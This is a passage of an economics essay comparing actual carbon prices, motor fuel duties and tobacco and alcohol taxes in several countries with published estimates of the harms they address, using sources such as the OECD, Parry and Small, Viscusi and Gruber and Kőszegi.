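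South Korea's permit market is an extreme case. It covers 78% of national emissions at $10 a ton but raised only $133 million in 2025, less than 30 cents per covered ton. The EU system raised $49 billion on a little over a billion tons, so its firms paid around $45 per covered ton on average, about half the market price. California raised $3.1 billion, or roughly $11 per covered ton. Emitters there pay more than that, because the state gives some permits to utilities, which must sell them and spend the proceeds on their customers or on cutting emissions.

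A carbon tax's stated rate can also overstate what emitters pay. The Netherlands has an industrial carbon levy of $102 a ton that nominally covers 45% of the country's emissions, but it raised nothing in 2025. Emitters owe only the difference between the levy rate and the EU permit price, and only on emissions above a benchmark.

### Fuel taxes and subsidies

A petrol tax discourages emissions even if it isn't called a carbon tax. The OECD's net effective carbon rate therefore adds fuel taxes to carbon taxes and permit prices, and subtracts subsidies that make fossil fuels cheaper. Averaged over all emissions, the rate fell from €19 a ton in 2021 to €15 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025). In 2026 money, €15 is about $18, which is about three times the $6 from carbon taxes and permits alone and 7% of EPA's estimate.

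The $18 figure is generous because it counts fuel taxes entirely as a price on carbon, which leaves nothing to cover the accidents and congestion that drivers also cause. Governments also use these taxes to pay for roads.

These charges also vary widely between fuels. Fuel taxes on road transport average €97 per ton of carbon dioxide where they apply, according to the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025). Coal causes 46% of emissions from energy use. Emitters pay an average of €4 a ton for coal emissions where governments tax them and €13 where governments require permits, and they pay nothing for a third of them. None of the 79 countries studied priced methane from livestock or other farm emissions not caused by burning fuel, though Denmark plans to tax them from 2030. A uniform charge with the same average would do more good under the squared rule.

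Counting fuel taxes also avoids mistaking a relabelled fuel tax for an increase in what emitters pay. When France introduced its carbon tax in 2014, it lowered the rest of its fuel tax by the same amount, so drivers paid no more at first. Slovenia cut fuel excise when it raised its carbon tax in 2024. Denmark plans to raise its carbon tax on fuels fivefold while halving the existing fuel duty.

The OECD gives rates and coverage for 71 countries in constant 2023 euros, and multiplying one by the other shows how much each charge adds per ton of total emissions:

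| Average charge over all emissions | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | €1.30 | €3.60 | €4.40 |
| Carbon taxes | €0.70 | €0.70 | €0.70 |
| Fuel excise taxes | €16.60 | €14.30 | €13.10 |
| Total, before subsidies | €18.70 | €18.70 | €18.20 |

Over those five years, permit markets doubled their coverage and their average price rose by half, but the overall charge on emissions fell slightly because fuel taxes lost more than permits gained. Some of that loss was temporary, since many governments cut fuel duty during the energy crisis of 2022 and began raising it again in 2024. But nearly two thirds of the fall in fuel taxes had happened by 2021. Currency movements also affect the totals, so the slight decline in the overall charge means little beyond the absence of an increase.

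### Rises, freezes and repeals

The average price on covered emissions has doubled in a decade, from about $10 in 2016. EPA's estimate also rises from year to year. Extending it back to 2016 suggests that the enacted share on covered emissions rose from roughly 0.05 to 0.08.

Most of the increase came from the EU. Its permit market opened in 2005, and after the financial crisis it had far more permits than emitters needed. The price stayed below €10 in most years from 2012 to 2017. In 2018 the EU agreed to shrink the cap faster and withdraw surplus permits from the market. The price briefly passed €100 in February 2023, a little under half of EPA's estimate for that year. It fell by almost half within a year and had recovered to €73 ($85) by April 2026.

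Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price of A$23 a ton in July 2012, covering about 60% of the country's emissions. The opposition campaigned against it, won the 2013 election and repealed it from July 2014. Carbon pricing returned in 2023 in a weaker form. Large industrial sites must now buy credits for emissions above their baseline, at about US$25 a ton in 2026, but pay nothing for emissions below it. The scheme covers 26% of national emissions.

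France froze its tax instead of repealing it. The rate rose every year from 2014 to reach €44.60 a ton in 2018, and the law scheduled further rises to €55 in 2019 and €86.20 in 2022. The "yellow vest" protests against fuel prices began in November 2018, and the government canceled the next rise within weeks. The rate hasn't changed since, and inflation has reduced its real value. The tax is now $52 a ton, an enacted share of 0.19.

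Canada's federal fuel charge began in 2019 at C$20 a ton, reached C$80 in 2024 and was due to rise to C$170 in 2030. The government set it to zero from 1 April 2025, and British Columbia cancelled its 2008 carbon tax at the same time. Large industrial emitters in most of Canada still face a price of C$95 (US$68), though mainly on emissions above a benchmark. The OECD's *Developments in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* (2025) reports that two months after the Canadian cancellations, a majority of the Dutch parliament backed a motion to abolish the levy that now raises nothing. Worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell 20% in 2025, mostly because of Canada, while permit revenue rose 13%, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

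Other governments have kept raising their rates. Iceland increased its tax by 59% in 2025. In 2026 Singapore raised its tax by 80%, to $35, and South Africa by 31%, to $18. Ireland has legislated a rise every year until 2030. The EU has begun charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, and it reduces the charge for any carbon price already paid abroad. That gives exporting countries a reason to charge their own firms and keep the money, and seems to have encouraged Türkiye and Viet Nam to develop permit markets.

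The EU's own carbon price may now be at risk. Under current law, industries protected by the import charge gradually lose their free permits from 2026. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that in November 2026 negotiators were considering a leaked compromise to shield industry from rising carbon costs, with concessions on free permits and foreign carbon credits. Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reported that the reform survived a key vote in early December, but lawmakers still disagreed about how quickly industry must pay. Withdrawing free permits more slowly would reduce what firms pay even if the market price held, and letting firms use foreign credits in place of permits would lower the price too.

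Coverage has climbed fairly steadily, from about 5% of world emissions in 2005 to 29% now, and repeals have reversed little of it. Prices have been much less steady. The OECD found that, after inflation, the average permit price barely changed between 2023 (€20.20) and 2025 (€20.70). The World Bank's average rose 7% in the following year, so that pause may already be over. But much of the rise since 2016 came from one market, whose price is still below its 2023 peak. France and Canada also both abandoned published schedules that would have brought their prices much closer to the estimate.

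If the average price on covered emissions kept doubling every ten years, it would catch up with EPA's rising estimate in the 2070s. Large economies would have to charge far more than they ever have. Only small countries now charge more than half the estimate.

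## Motor fuel: below the estimate in the United States, above it in Britain

A petrol tax that covered only climate damage would be too low, because driving also harms people in other ways. Exhaust fumes make people nearby ill, each car slows the traffic behind it, and some cars hit pedestrians or other vehicles. Heavy lorries also wear out the roads, but this cost is small per gallon and ordinary cars cause very little of it.

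Only carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel burned. Congestion and accidents depend on how far, where and when people drive. Local air pollution also depends more on distance than on fuel, because regulators limit what a new car may emit per mile, however much petrol it uses.

### From miles to gallons

The obvious way to turn harm per mile into harm per gallon is to multiply by miles per gallon. That gives too high a figure for setting a fuel tax. When petrol gets dearer, people drive less, but they also buy more economical cars, and a gallon saved by a better engine leaves the traffic jam as long as before. Parry and Small, in *Does Britain or The United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?*, published in 2005, allowed for this:

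marginal external cost per gallon = *carbon* + *β* × *miles per gallon* × (*pollution* + *congestion* + *accidents*)

The three costs in brackets are per mile, and *β* is the fraction of saved petrol that comes from driving less. Parry and Small set *β* at 0.4 and put the fuel economy of American cars under the recommended tax at 22.6 miles a gallon, so each gallon saved removes only about 9 miles of driving. They estimate the harm from each mile driven in America at 2 cents for pollution, 3.5 cents for congestion and 3 cents for accidents. Over 9 miles that comes to 77 cents, and adding 6 cents for carbon brings the total to 83 cents.

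For Britain they used 7 cents a mile for congestion, partly because the country is more crowded, and 2.4 cents for accidents. The congestion figures for both countries are lower than those in the underlying studies because commuters, who fill the busiest roads, respond least to fuel prices, so a fuel tax mostly reduces driving on emptier roads. The accident figures exclude the risks that drivers impose on themselves.

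The recommended tax differs a little from the external cost because the government can use the revenue to cut taxes on wages:

recommended tax = *marginal external cost* / (1 + *m*) + *revenue component* + *congestion feedback*

Here *m* is the damage to the economy from raising one more dollar by taxing wages, about 12 cents in the United States and 18 cents in Britain. Dividing by 1 + *m* lowers the tax, because petrol is a narrower tax base than wages and so a less efficient source of revenue. The revenue component raises the tax, because drivers don't cut back much when petrol prices rise. The feedback term accounts for people spending some of the time they save in traffic on work, which the government taxes.

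| US cents per US gallon, 2000 prices | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 6 | 6 |
| Local pollution | 18 | 20 |
| Congestion | 32 | 72 |
| Accidents | 27 | 25 |
| Marginal external cost | 83 | 123 |
| Adjustment for the narrow base | −9 | −19 |
| Revenue component | 26 | 23 |
| Congestion feedback | 1 | 7 |
| Recommended tax | 101 | 134 |
| Actual tax | 40 | 280 |

The American tax was less than half the recommended rate and 0.48 times the external cost alone. The British tax was more than double the recommended rate and 2.3 times the external cost alone. Parry and Small also drew random values for the uncertain quantities 1,000 times. The optimal tax was below the actual tax in 1% of the draws for the United States and 98% for Britain.

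By the squared rule, the British tax was slightly worse than no tax. Parry and Small's simulations give a better result for Britain. They assume that drivers respond to percentage changes in price, so an extra dollar of tax prevents fewer purchases when petrol is already expensive. Their results imply that Britain's tax left about 31% of the loss that would occur with no tax, and that America's left about 26%. Correcting the tax would still have gained more in Britain, where the gain was 23% of pre-tax spending on petrol, against 7% in the United States.

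The average British gallon did $3.48 of harm if every mile driven on it counts, which is more than the $2.80 tax. The lower estimate counts only the miles that a tax would prevent. It is the right one for setting a fuel tax, but the higher figure better shows whether motorists pay for the damage they do. Much of the apparent overcharge in Britain therefore reflects how poorly a fuel tax targets traffic.

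### Freezes and cuts

Neither federal nor state gasoline taxes in the United States have kept up with inflation. The Clinton administration made a major effort to raise the federal tax in 1993 and got about 4 cents. The rate was still 18.4 cents a gallon in October 2026, according to Nunez's *Trump Considers Temporary Halt on 18.4-Cent Federal Gasoline Tax* (2026). Prices have risen about 2.3-fold since 1993, so the tax would have to be about 42 cents to match its 1993 value. State taxes averaged 22 cents in 2000, according to Resources' *Is Gasoline Undertaxed in the United States*, and now average somewhat over 30 cents. The combined tax is a little over 50 cents, or about 27 cents in 2000 dollars.

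British fuel duty was 58p a litre from 2011 until the government cut it by 5p during the Ukraine war. Lyon (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Chancellor, John Healey, held it at 53p in October 2026, the fifteenth consecutive year without a rise. Consumer prices have gone up by roughly 55% since 2011, so the duty has lost about 40% of its real value.

Inflation erodes the US federal rate unless Congress raises it. British budgets, by contrast, assume that duty will rise with inflation, so a chancellor who wants to hold the rate steady has to cancel or postpone the increase. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) postponed the latest increase until July 2027.

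British prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so 53p a litre is now worth about 26.5p in 2000 money. At Parry and Small's conversion of 50p a litre to $2.80 a gallon, that is nearly $1.50, about a tenth above the $1.34 they recommended for Britain. Inflation has closed most of the gap between the British tax and their recommendation, but has widened the gap in the United States.

The 2026 oil shock led to more cuts. The war on Iran began in late February. Fossil fuel prices rose 83% in the year to September, according to an official British forecast quoted in Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). In the spring, the Financial Times' *Energy tax cuts spread to 39 economies as fuel prices jump* reported that the number of countries cutting energy taxes had doubled in a month to 39, 19 of them in Europe, although the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had urged restraint. *Dozens of countries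 have lowered energy taxes or taken other policy steps* (Prozorovsky, 2026) reported that 55 countries had adjusted energy taxes by 12 June. Turkey lowered its fuel tax, and Spain cut value-added tax on fuel and suspended an excise duty on hydrocarbons.

The US federal gas tax remained in force at least until early October, though Georgia, Indiana, Kentucky and Utah gave drivers some relief from state taxes. In September, a group of House Republicans tried and failed to force a vote on suspending the federal tax, according to Roll Call's *Gas tax holiday bill on ice despite House rule fracas* (2026). Three weeks later, KSL's *Trump says he is thinking about suspending federal gas tax* reported that President Trump was considering a suspension as high pump prices threatened Republicans in the midterm elections.

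An oil shock is a poor reason to cut a Pigouvian tax, because a litre of petrol does about as much harm at a high price as at a low one, apart from some relief in congestion as people drive less. Governments also find these cuts hard to reverse. Britain's 5p cut, introduced as temporary, will be more than five years old by July 2027. By September, only about 30% of the year's energy support measures had expired, while another 40% were still running and went to rich and poor alike (OECD, 2026).

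### Newer estimates of the harm

*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper with Parry among its co-authors, estimated what fuel should have cost in 170 countries in 2024. It found that petrol was underpriced in all 25 countries it discussed in detail, including Britain. It put congestion costs at more than 65 US cents a litre in both Britain and the United States, and carbon costs at about 20 cents, for a total of more than 85 cents. British duty was worth about 68 cents a litre in 2024, and the combined American tax about 14 cents. The enacted shares are therefore below 0.8 in Britain and below 0.17 in the United States, before counting accidents or air pollution.

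Congestion is the main reason the conclusion about Britain changed. With the IMF's average driving share of 0.32, a congestion cost of 65 cents a litre implies about 22 cents a mile, even if cars average 35 miles a gallon. At the same prices, Parry and Small's figures were about 13 cents for Britain and 6 cents for the United States. Black and colleagues used traffic data from 400 cities to work out the average delay per kilometre in each country, then multiplied it by four to get the delay that one more car imposes on everyone else. Four is a standard multiple, but halving it could nearly close the British gap. Most of the American gap would remain.

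The cost of carbon matters almost as much. Parry and Small's estimate of 6 cents a gallon for climate damage corresponds to about $7 per ton of carbon dioxide. They wrote that climate damage would remain the smallest of the four external costs even if tripled. EPA's estimate for 2026 is about $1.22 a gallon in 2000 dollars, which makes climate damage the largest. The table puts different carbon costs into Parry and Small's formula, leaves their other costs unchanged, and compares the totals with 2026 taxes of about 27 cents in the United States and $1.48 in Britain, also in 2000 dollars.

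| Cost of carbon | US external cost per gallon | US enacted share | British external cost per gallon | British enacted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and Small | $0.83 | 0.33 | $1.23 | 1.2 |
| Median in Tol's database | $1.02 | 0.26 | $1.42 | 1.04 |
| EPA | $1.99 | 0.14 | $2.39 | 0.62 |

The American tax is far below the estimate in every row of the table. Britain's was clearly above the estimate in 2000, but whether it still is depends on the carbon figure. It is probably now below, because EPA's carbon figure is the better benchmark and the table probably understates congestion. The table still uses the 2000 estimates for costs other than carbon, but people value their time more as incomes rise. The IMF's carbon figure of $85 a ton is fairly low, and it is the price needed to limit warming to 2°C, not an estimate of damage. Using EPA's figure instead would roughly triple the carbon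 cost of a litre.

### Revenue or harm

British governments have defended high fuel taxes as a way to reduce pollution and traffic and as a source of revenue. Around 2000 the tax raised nearly a quarter as much as personal income tax and, according to RFF's *Is Gasoline Undertaxed in The US*, several times what the government spent on roads. Labour ministers argued that cutting it would mean closing schools and hospitals. American rules reserve most fuel tax revenue for roads, which makes it hard to justify a rate higher than road spending requires.

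Efficient revenue-raising can't explain the British rate. In Parry and Small's model, the need for revenue adds 23 cents a gallon to the optimal tax, but the adjustment for the narrow base subtracts 19. A finance ministry may still favour petrol duty because it is easy to collect and people keep paying it. Parry and Small thought politics was the most likely explanation for both countries' rates, citing the greater demand for convenient revenue in Britain, and widespread car use and a strong oil and motor lobby in the United States.

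Voters' behaviour gives the revenue explanation some support. Although fuel protests in September 2000 suggested that the tax had reached its political limit, the Conservatives' promise at the 2001 election to cut it by 6p a litre made little impression on voters worried about public services.

Britain charges the same 53p on petrol and diesel, which also suggests that nobody set the duty by measuring harm. Across the countries that Black and colleagues discuss, the cost of local pollution averages about 90 cents a litre for diesel and is 10 cents or less for petrol in most of them. Lorries cause less congestion per litre because they travel fewer miles on each litre, so the total harm from the two fuels could be similar, but an exact match would be a coincidence.

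The need for revenue seems to explain why British fuel duty became so high, but it explains the long freeze less well. Governments were short of money for much of the period after 2011 and still let the duty lose value. The aim of pricing harm explains the freeze even less, because estimates of climate damage were rising at the same time.

### Electric cars

The driver of an electric car pays no fuel tax but takes up as much road as any other driver. A higher petrol tax encourages people to switch to electric cars, which cuts emissions but not congestion. Black and colleagues found that allowing for this switching lowers the driving share for petrol from 0.43 to 0.32, so each litre that a tax saves removes about a quarter less traffic. As switching gets easier, a fuel tax becomes a worse way to charge drivers for congestion and accidents, even if the costs of both stay the same.

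A tax per mile would reach both kinds of car. Parry and Small put the best rate at 14 cents a mile in the United States and 15.5 cents in Britain, in 2000 prices, if the tax fully replaced fuel tax. In the United States, the gain would be nearly four times the gain from correcting the fuel tax. In Britain, a 14.5-cent mileage tax that raised the same money as the existing fuel duty would do more good than any change in the duty's rate. By this estimate, Britain in 2000 was collecting roughly the right amount from motorists but would have done better to tax mileage instead of fuel.

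Parry and Small could drop the fuel tax because they valued carbon at only 6 cents a gallon. With carbon at EPA's figure, a government would need a fuel tax as well as a mileage charge, or drivers would have too little reason to choose fuel-efficient cars. The carbon part alone would be about 62 cents a litre, a little less than the current British fuel tax and more than four times the American one.

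## Alcohol and tobacco: whether harm to the user counts

Parry and Small left the risks that drivers impose on themselves out of the external cost of petrol. The same exclusion matters far more for cigarettes and alcohol, because most of the harm from smoking and much of the harm from drinking falls on the user. The tax on a pack of cigarettes can be several times the right rate or a small fraction of it, depending on whose losses are counted.

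### Do smokers and drinkers pay their way?

In *The Taxes of Sin* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1989), Willard Manning and colleagues asked whether excise taxes, which are taxes on particular products, covered the costs that smokers and drinkers impose on everyone else.

Manning and colleagues compared costs over whole lifetimes because smokers die younger and miss some of the most expensive years of old age, so comparing one year's medical bills would have overstated the cost of smoking. Their comparison group was imaginary "non-smoking smokers", people who resemble smokers in other ways but never smoke, so that the effects of smokers' other habits weren't counted as effects of tobacco. They added up what each group takes from shared funds, such as health insurance, sick pay and pensions, subtracted what it pays in, and discounted the difference between the groups to a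 present value.

*External Costs of Risky Health Behaviors* (Zohrabian and Philipson, 2010) reports that, at a 5% discount rate, a smoker cost others $1,000 over a lifetime, or 15 cents a pack in 1986 dollars, excluding harm to the smoker's family. The federal tax alone was 16 cents a pack at the time, and states added their own taxes, so smokers paid more in tax than they cost people outside their families.

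Alcohol taxes covered only about half of the external cost of drinking. A heavy drinker cost others $42,000 over a lifetime, 42 times as much as a smoker, and more than 90% of that came from drunk driving, crime and property damage. Newhouse and Keeler, who co-wrote the study, argued for higher federal alcohol taxes in a newspaper article, *Make Drinkers Pay Social Cost Imbibing* (1989). They wanted heavy drinkers to pay more of the costs they impose on others, whatever the effect on the budget deficit.

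### Pensions never drawn

Part of the reason the cost of smoking came out so low is that smokers pay into pension schemes for most of their working lives and then collect for fewer years. Gruber, an economist at MIT, calls this the "death benefit". Viscusi (1994), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, updated the calculation, allowed for the lower tar content of newer cigarettes, and found that smokers save other people money:

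| Effect on others, at a 3% discount rate | Cents per pack, 1993 dollars |
|---|---|
| Medical care | +55 |
| Taxes that smokers don't live to pay | +40 |
| Group life insurance | +14 |
| Fires and sick leave | +2 |
| Nursing homes | −23 |
| Pensions | −119 |
| Total (items are rounded) | −30 |

Taken at face value, this would justify a subsidy for cigarettes. The actual tax was 53 cents a pack.

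The total depends heavily on the discount rate, because many of the medical bills come before 65 and the pension savings come after it. A pack saves others $1.63 with no discounting but costs them 32 cents at a 5% rate. A lower discount rate has the opposite effect on estimates for carbon, where it raises the harm.

Other estimates were much higher. The Tax Foundation reported that researchers at the University of California and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the medical cost of smoking at $50 billion for 1993, or $2.06 a pack. This gross figure includes care that smokers pay for themselves and doesn't subtract the later medical costs avoided because smokers die earlier.

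The accounting credits the pension that a dead smoker never draws, because that money benefits other people. It puts no value on the years of life lost, because that loss is the smoker's own and so isn't an external cost. Many people find it repugnant to count an early death as a saving, and the accounting does look lopsided, but it follows from the definition of an external cost. An analyst who dropped the pension savings and kept the medical bills would get a net cost of 89 cents a pack and conclude that the tax was too low, but only by counting the costs to other people and ignoring a saving to them.

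A better objection is that the saving comes from the pension rules as much as from smoking. If a government raised the retirement age, the external cost of a cigarette would change even though the cigarette did the same damage. Snowdon pointed out in *The Wages of Sin Taxes* that a government that only wanted people to cover their own public costs would have a better case for taxing fruit and vegetables, because healthy people live longer and cost more. Snowdon meant this as an argument against sin taxes, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the public accounts are the right measure of harm.

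### Second-hand smoke and families

Manning and colleagues left out second-hand smoke because they thought the evidence was too thin. Viscusi included it, but warned that the risk estimates were shaky, especially for heart disease. His central estimate of the cost of second-hand smoke was 27 cents a pack, almost all from heart disease, and including it brought the total external cost of smoking to about zero. If the harm came without delay and the highest risk estimates were right, smokers would cost others about 90 cents a pack, well above the tax.

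An EPA study estimated that banning smoking in all workplaces would bring benefits equivalent to $2.45 to $4.45 a pack in 1993 dollars, at least nine times Viscusi's central estimate. Viscusi had discounted the deaths for the years between exposure and disease, assumed that victims lose about 12 years of life, and reduced the risk in line with falling tar levels. The evidence of harm has since become stronger. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in nonsmokers, and one estimate cited by Zohrabian and Philipson puts the heart deaths at 46,000 a year. But many workplaces and restaurants now ban smoking, which reduces the harm left for a tax to address.

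Viscusi also excluded deaths from second-hand smoke at home, on the grounds that smokers may already take their families' welfare into account. Economists often treat a family as a single decision-maker. This assumption is somewhat plausible for a spouse, who presumably knew about the smoking before marrying, but much less so for children, who don't choose their parents, or for a baby whose mother smoked during pregnancy. Evans, Ringel and Stech (1999), in *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking*, estimated the cost of smoking in pregnancy at 42 to 72 cents a pack in 1994 dollars, which is more than Manning's entire external cost even after adjusting for inflation. None of these figures includes the grief of relatives and friends, an omission that the Boston Fed's *Taxing Habits* noted in two of the main studies.

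Frank Sloan and colleagues estimated the full costs of smoking for people who were 24 in 2000 at $32.78 a pack for smokers, $5.44 for spouses and infants, and $2.20 for everyone else. Cigarette taxes averaged 76 cents a pack, about a third of what was needed to cover even the costs to everyone else. One of the researchers later wrote, in The Incidental Economist's *The cost of smoking-IV (external costs)*, that taxes had been too low at the time of the study but had since risen dramatically.

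Sloan's estimate of $2.20 is an outlier. In the Cato Institute's *Smoking Internalities*, Gruber described a fairly strong consensus that the measured external costs are 40 cents a pack or less, though the literature had not focused on second-hand smoke. If harm to infants counts, as it surely should, the external cost is higher, but still small compared with the cost to smokers.

### Harm to the smoker's future self

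Viscusi found that smokers, on the whole, overestimate the danger of smoking, which suggested that they need no tax for their own protection. Gruber and Botond Kőszegi argued in 2001 that smokers can understand the risks and still smoke more than they want to. They used the term "internality" for the harm that people do to their future selves and fail to take into account when choosing.

They were answering a 1988 model of "rational addiction" by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. In that model each cigarette strengthens later cravings, smokers know this, and they plan for it. A smoker who lights up has already weighed the costs, so only harm to others justifies a tax. Gruber and Kőszegi kept the cravings but changed how smokers weigh the future:

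value today = *U*₀ + *β*(*δU*₁ + *δ*²*U*₂ + *δ*³*U*₃ + …)

Here *U*₀ is wellbeing this month, *U*₁ is wellbeing next month, and so on. *δ* is an ordinary discount factor. *β* is less than 1 and reduces the weight on every month after this one.

Suppose *β* is 0.9, *δ* is 1, and a pack gives $10 of enjoyment now and does $10.50 of harm later. Today the harm counts as only $9.45, so the smoker smokes. When the smoker thinks about next month's pack, both the enjoyment and the harm are in the future, so *β* reduces both by the same proportion and the pack isn't worth smoking. But when next month arrives, the enjoyment is immediate and only the harm is discounted, so the smoker smokes again.

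Teenagers' predictions fit this pattern. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were about as likely to be smoking five years later (74%) as those who expected to continue (72%).

Gruber and Kőszegi calculated the harm to smokers from a value of a statistical life of $6.4 million, which made an extra year at the end of a smoker's life worth about $99,000. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average. The lost years cost an average of $30.45 per pack smoked, excluding illness. A more detailed calculation in a later paper gave $35.64.

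The right tax is much smaller than this, because smokers already take most of the harm into account. With *β* at 0.9 they ignore a tenth of it, or $3.05 a pack. The tax should be smaller still for smokers who foresee their own weakness, because they hold back today to keep later cravings down:

tax = (1 − *β*)*H* × [1 − *δ*(1 − *d*)(1 + *λ*)] / [1 − *δ*(1 − *d*)(1 + (1 − *β*)*λ*)]

*H* is the future harm from a pack, *d* is the share of the craving that fades each month, and *λ* measures how strongly past smoking raises present smoking. With *d* at 0.6 and *λ* at 0.7, values that fit how quickly smoking settled after tax changes, the fraction on the right is 0.56 and the tax is $1.70. Gruber and Kőszegi took about $1 as a safe lower bound. In their later paper, they calculated $2.00 with *β* at 0.9 and $9.37 with *β* at 0.6.

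The value of *β* is the weak point. Gruber and Kőszegi took it mainly from experiments on how people trade present rewards for future ones, and they acknowledged that they had not proved that smokers behave this way. They found that smoking falls after a legislature passes a tax increase but before the increase takes effect. This shows that smokers look ahead, but Becker and Murphy's model also predicts the fall. The value placed on a smoker's life may also be too high, since smokers accept dangerous jobs for less extra pay than nonsmokers do.

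Still, the argument holds even if smokers' self-control lapses only slightly. A smoker who overlooks 2% of the $30.45 in harm to themselves overlooks 61 cents a pack, which is more than the consensus estimate of harm to everyone else.

The tax is also less paternalistic than it looks, because in the model a small tax benefits smokers with a self-control problem at every age, including their current one. Smoking slightly less today barely reduces their well-being, and they already want to smoke less later. Smokers without a self-control problem lose, because they pay the tax but don't need help with self-control.

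Poor smokers pay a larger share of their income in cigarette tax than richer smokers do. According to Viscusi, the tax took about 5% of income from smokers earning under $10,000 in 1990 and 0.4% from those earning over $50,000. Gruber and Kőszegi replied that poor smokers also cut back more when prices rise, so they benefit more from smoking less. Assuming that smokers have a serious self-control problem and that life is valued equally across income groups, they found that the tax helped every group, especially the poorest.

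### The enacted share for a pack of cigarettes

The US federal cigarette tax is $1.01 a pack. The median state tax was $1.57 in 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Sin Taxes Healthy for State Budgets* (2018). The average state tax is now a little under $2, so the combined federal and state tax on an average pack is about $3, excluding local taxes, general sales tax and the payments that cigarette makers owe the states under a 1998 legal settlement.

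| What counts as harm | Estimate per pack | In 2026 dollars | Enacted share at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared funds, 3% discount rate (Viscusi) | −$0.30 | −$0.70 | No tax justified |
| Shared funds, 5% discount rate (Manning) | $0.15 | $0.45 | 6.7 |
| The same, plus smoking in pregnancy and fires | $0.31–0.52 | $0.95–1.55 | 1.9–3.2 |
| All costs outside the family (Sloan) | $2.20 | $4.20 | 0.7 |
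| 40 cents of external cost plus a mild self-control problem | $2.40 | $4.40 | 0.7 |
| All costs outside the family, plus spouses and infants (Sloan) | $7.64 | $14.70 | 0.2 |
| 40 cents of external cost plus a severe self-control problem | $9.77 | $18 | 0.17 |
| All costs, including everything smokers lose (Sloan) | $40.42 | $78 | 0.04 |

The last row is too broad for setting a tax, because it includes harm that smokers knowingly accept. The other rows are all somewhat defensible. On a strict definition of external cost that includes infants, today's tax is probably above the estimate, unless Sloan is right or second-hand smoke still does a great deal of harm. Resources' *Tobacco Taxation in the European Union and United States* similarly argues that externalities can hardly justify American tobacco taxes, let alone the higher European ones. If smokers have even a mild self-control problem,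 the American tax is somewhat too low.

The loss from a wrong tax rate grows with the square of the error, so a $3 tax does about 35 times as much damage if the right rate is $18 as it does if the right rate is 45 cents. A government that gave the $18 figure even a modest chance of being right would therefore have good reason to set a tax above the narrow estimate of 45 cents.

### The cost of a drink

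The CDC put the cost of excessive drinking in the United States at $249 billion for 2010, or about $2.05 per drink sold (roughly $3.10 in 2026 prices). Most of this is lost work, including wages that drinkers themselves lose, so the total is not a measure of external cost. *Are Higher Alcohol Taxes Justified?* (Heien 1995) made the same objection to earlier federal totals, which counted drunk drivers' own deaths as a cost and were more than half lost wages.

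Governments bore about 40% of the CDC's total, or 82 cents a drink. In a similar estimate for 2006, drinkers and their families bore a little over 40%, and insurers, crime victims and others bore the rest. If the 2010 costs were divided the same way, the harm to people outside the drinker's family was about $1.20 a drink, or $1.80 in 2026 prices. This figure is probably too low in one respect, because the CDC valued deaths by lost earnings rather than the value of a statistical life.

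Estimates of alcohol's external cost also depend on whose deaths are counted. In 1993, 13,984 people died in US crashes that involved a drunk driver, pedestrian or cyclist. Heien counted only 2,040 of these deaths as external. That count excludes the drunk drivers themselves, who made up more than half of the dead, and their roughly 2,400 passengers. Heien argued that most of the passengers knew the driver's condition and chose to get in. At $10 million a death, including them would add about 20 cents to the estimated external cost of each drink, nearly four times the federal tax on a beer. Excluding all of them seems hard to justify, since they were often the driver's spouse or children.

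Heien's estimate most favourable to drinkers is weaker still. In it, drinkers save others $21.6 billion a year because their medical care cost an average of $3,295, compared with $4,430 for nondrinkers. But people often stop drinking because they are ill, so the comparison is poor evidence of alcohol's effect on medical costs.

The table shows the tax on one American standard drink, which is 12 ounces of beer, 5 ounces of wine or 1.5 ounces of spirits. Illinois's beer tax is near the middle of the range for US states, and its taxes on wine and spirits are fairly high. The British figures are duty at 2025 rates for the same amount of alcohol.

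| Cents per drink | US federal | Illinois | US total | Enacted share at $1.80 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 0.04 | about 51 |
| Wine | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.05 | about 69 |
| Spirits | 12.7 | 10.0 | 22.7 | 0.13 | about 77 |

The American shares are much smaller than those for cigarettes, and they stay below 0.2 even if only the costs to governments count. Tax can still be a large part of the price of cheap alcohol. In New York City, a large bottle of vodka can sell for $11.99, of which $7.97 is tax, according to the Cato Institute's *Who Pays Sin Taxes*. But the bottle holds about 39 drinks, so the tax is only about 20 cents a drink.

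Britain taxes spirits at more than three times the American rate and beer at nearly seven times. Snowdon claimed in 2012 that British alcohol taxes exceeded the costs of drinking to the government by several billion pounds. The taxes could still fall short under a wider definition of external costs, because the government doesn't bear most of what an assault or a crash costs its victim.

### Who pays a flat tax

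Only about 7% of American adults abused alcohol by the psychiatric definition that Heien used. Heien regarded the tax as a cost to moderate drinkers and argued that estimates of the harm from abuse can't justify raising it unless they also account for the enjoyment those drinkers lose.

In the earlier example, allowing for moderate drinkers lowered the right tax rate to about half the average harm. Half of $1.80 is 90 cents, and the American tax on a beer is less than a tenth of that, so poor targeting explains only a small part of the gap.

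The amount of alcohol people drink is also a poor measure of the danger they pose to others. The Boston Fed suggested that this danger may depend more on how much drinkers drive. A charge on drunk driving would target that harm directly, but penalties have also been too low. Each occasion of drunk driving cost other people about $60 in 1986 dollars, while drunk drivers paid an average of $16 in penalties, according to studies reviewed by Zohrabian and Philipson. The enacted share was therefore 0.27. Most drunk drivers are never caught, so the fine for those who are would have to be very large to bring the average up to $60. An alcohol tax is less precisely targeted but applies to every drunk driver.

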